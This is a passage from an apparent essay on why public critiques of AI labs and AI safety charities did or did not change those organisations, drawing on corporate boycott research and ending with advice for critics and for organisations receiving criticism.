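The companies in these studies could usually give critics what they wanted and carry on with their main business. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and said it would increase its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%. But critics who want a frontier lab to stop building more powerful models are asking it to give up its main product.

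Progress is also harder to measure. A researcher can compare a factory's emissions before and after a campaign, but nobody can measure how much a new safety policy reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. Labs can therefore get credit for adopting a policy when outsiders don't know whether it did any good.

Pressure from shareholders is weaker too, at least at Anthropic. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* reports that activist shareholders have a greater effect than boycotts on a company's long-term financial performance. But Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders on most matters. King's method also can't be applied to Anthropic's share price yet, because the company will not have 239 days of trading until late 2027. Its shares rose by 17% on the first day, and a fall of half a percent would be undetectable among changes of that size.

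Labs depend much more than most companies on a few skilled employees who care about the same dangers as the labs' critics. Charities such as MIRI and Redwood have no share price or consumers, but losing one funder could close them. Critics of a lab should therefore focus especially on its staff, and critics of a charity on its donors.

### Why the counts are only a rough guide

Twenty critiques are too few to support firm conclusions. Among the 11 claims that were either borne out or in the bottom group, a gap at least as large as the one in the table would appear by chance about 20% of the time, even if the truth of a claim had no effect on whether an organisation changed. At least half of the cases also concern OpenAI or Anthropic, so one company's habits can look like a general rule.

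The table also covers only famous critiques, which are not typical. King's studies have a similar weakness, because he found boycotts through national newspapers and so missed any that weren't reported there.

The explanations also tend to occur together. The four critiques that were the main cause of a change were all specific, correct and easy to act on, so the table can't show which of these qualities mattered most. It is also easier to judge whether a remedy was easy after an organisation has accepted it. A fairer test would be to record, on the day each new critique appears, how difficult it would probably be to act on, and then count the results in a few years.

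### Writing a critique

Critiques were harder to dismiss when the critic published the evidence along with the conclusion. Piper published OpenAI's documents, and titotal examined the forecasters' code, so neither organisation could dismiss the criticism as a matter of opinion. Habryka's report of secret agreements at Anthropic was true, but readers could not check it until the company confirmed it.

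Critics are more likely to change an organisation's strategy when they ask for something it can do soon, separately from any larger demand. Piper's report identified a specific rule for OpenAI to repeal, whereas Hao's did not.

When a remedy would be expensive, critics should find out who can require it and approach those people before they decide. This worked for the opponents of OpenAI's restructuring, while the signers of the 2023 pause letter appealed mostly to the labs, and no lab paused.

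Showing the organisation a draft can prevent mistakes and reveal which reforms have already started. Karnofsky did this in 2012. Omega did too but still got a comparison of Redwood's funding wrong, so critics still need to check their figures. A critic who works in the same field should also disclose any competing interest, as Open Philanthropy's advisers needed to when they judged MIRI's research.

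Finally, critics should write down what would change their minds and go back to check. Karnofsky did both with his 2012 critique. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he also resolved to spend more time investigating strange ideas that might be important, and to require less proof that people were neglecting an idea rather than rejecting it for good reasons.

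### Receiving a critique

An organisation should quickly admit whatever is true in a critique, even if it disputes the rest. Epoch did this when the contractor complained about its hidden funding. King gives similar advice to companies with good reputations, because long disputes attract coverage. But he was writing about limiting damage, and an organisation should not concede a false claim just to end an argument.

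Rewarding people who find errors is inexpensive, and the *AI 2027* team rewarded titotal without giving up its forecast. By contrast, Conjecture's hostile reply to Omega made it harder for readers to notice that Conjecture had agreed with part of the criticism.

An organisation that thinks its critics can't understand its work should name a result that would prove it wrong. The DeepMind interpretability team's comparison of its method with a simpler one was a test of this kind, unlike MIRI's 2016 forecast of its own reviews.

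An organisation that weakens a promise should say so where people will look first. Anthropic openly announced the end of its pledge to pause, but it had earlier left a dropped commitment out of its main list of changes. Critics who found the omission had good reason to read every later version more suspiciously.
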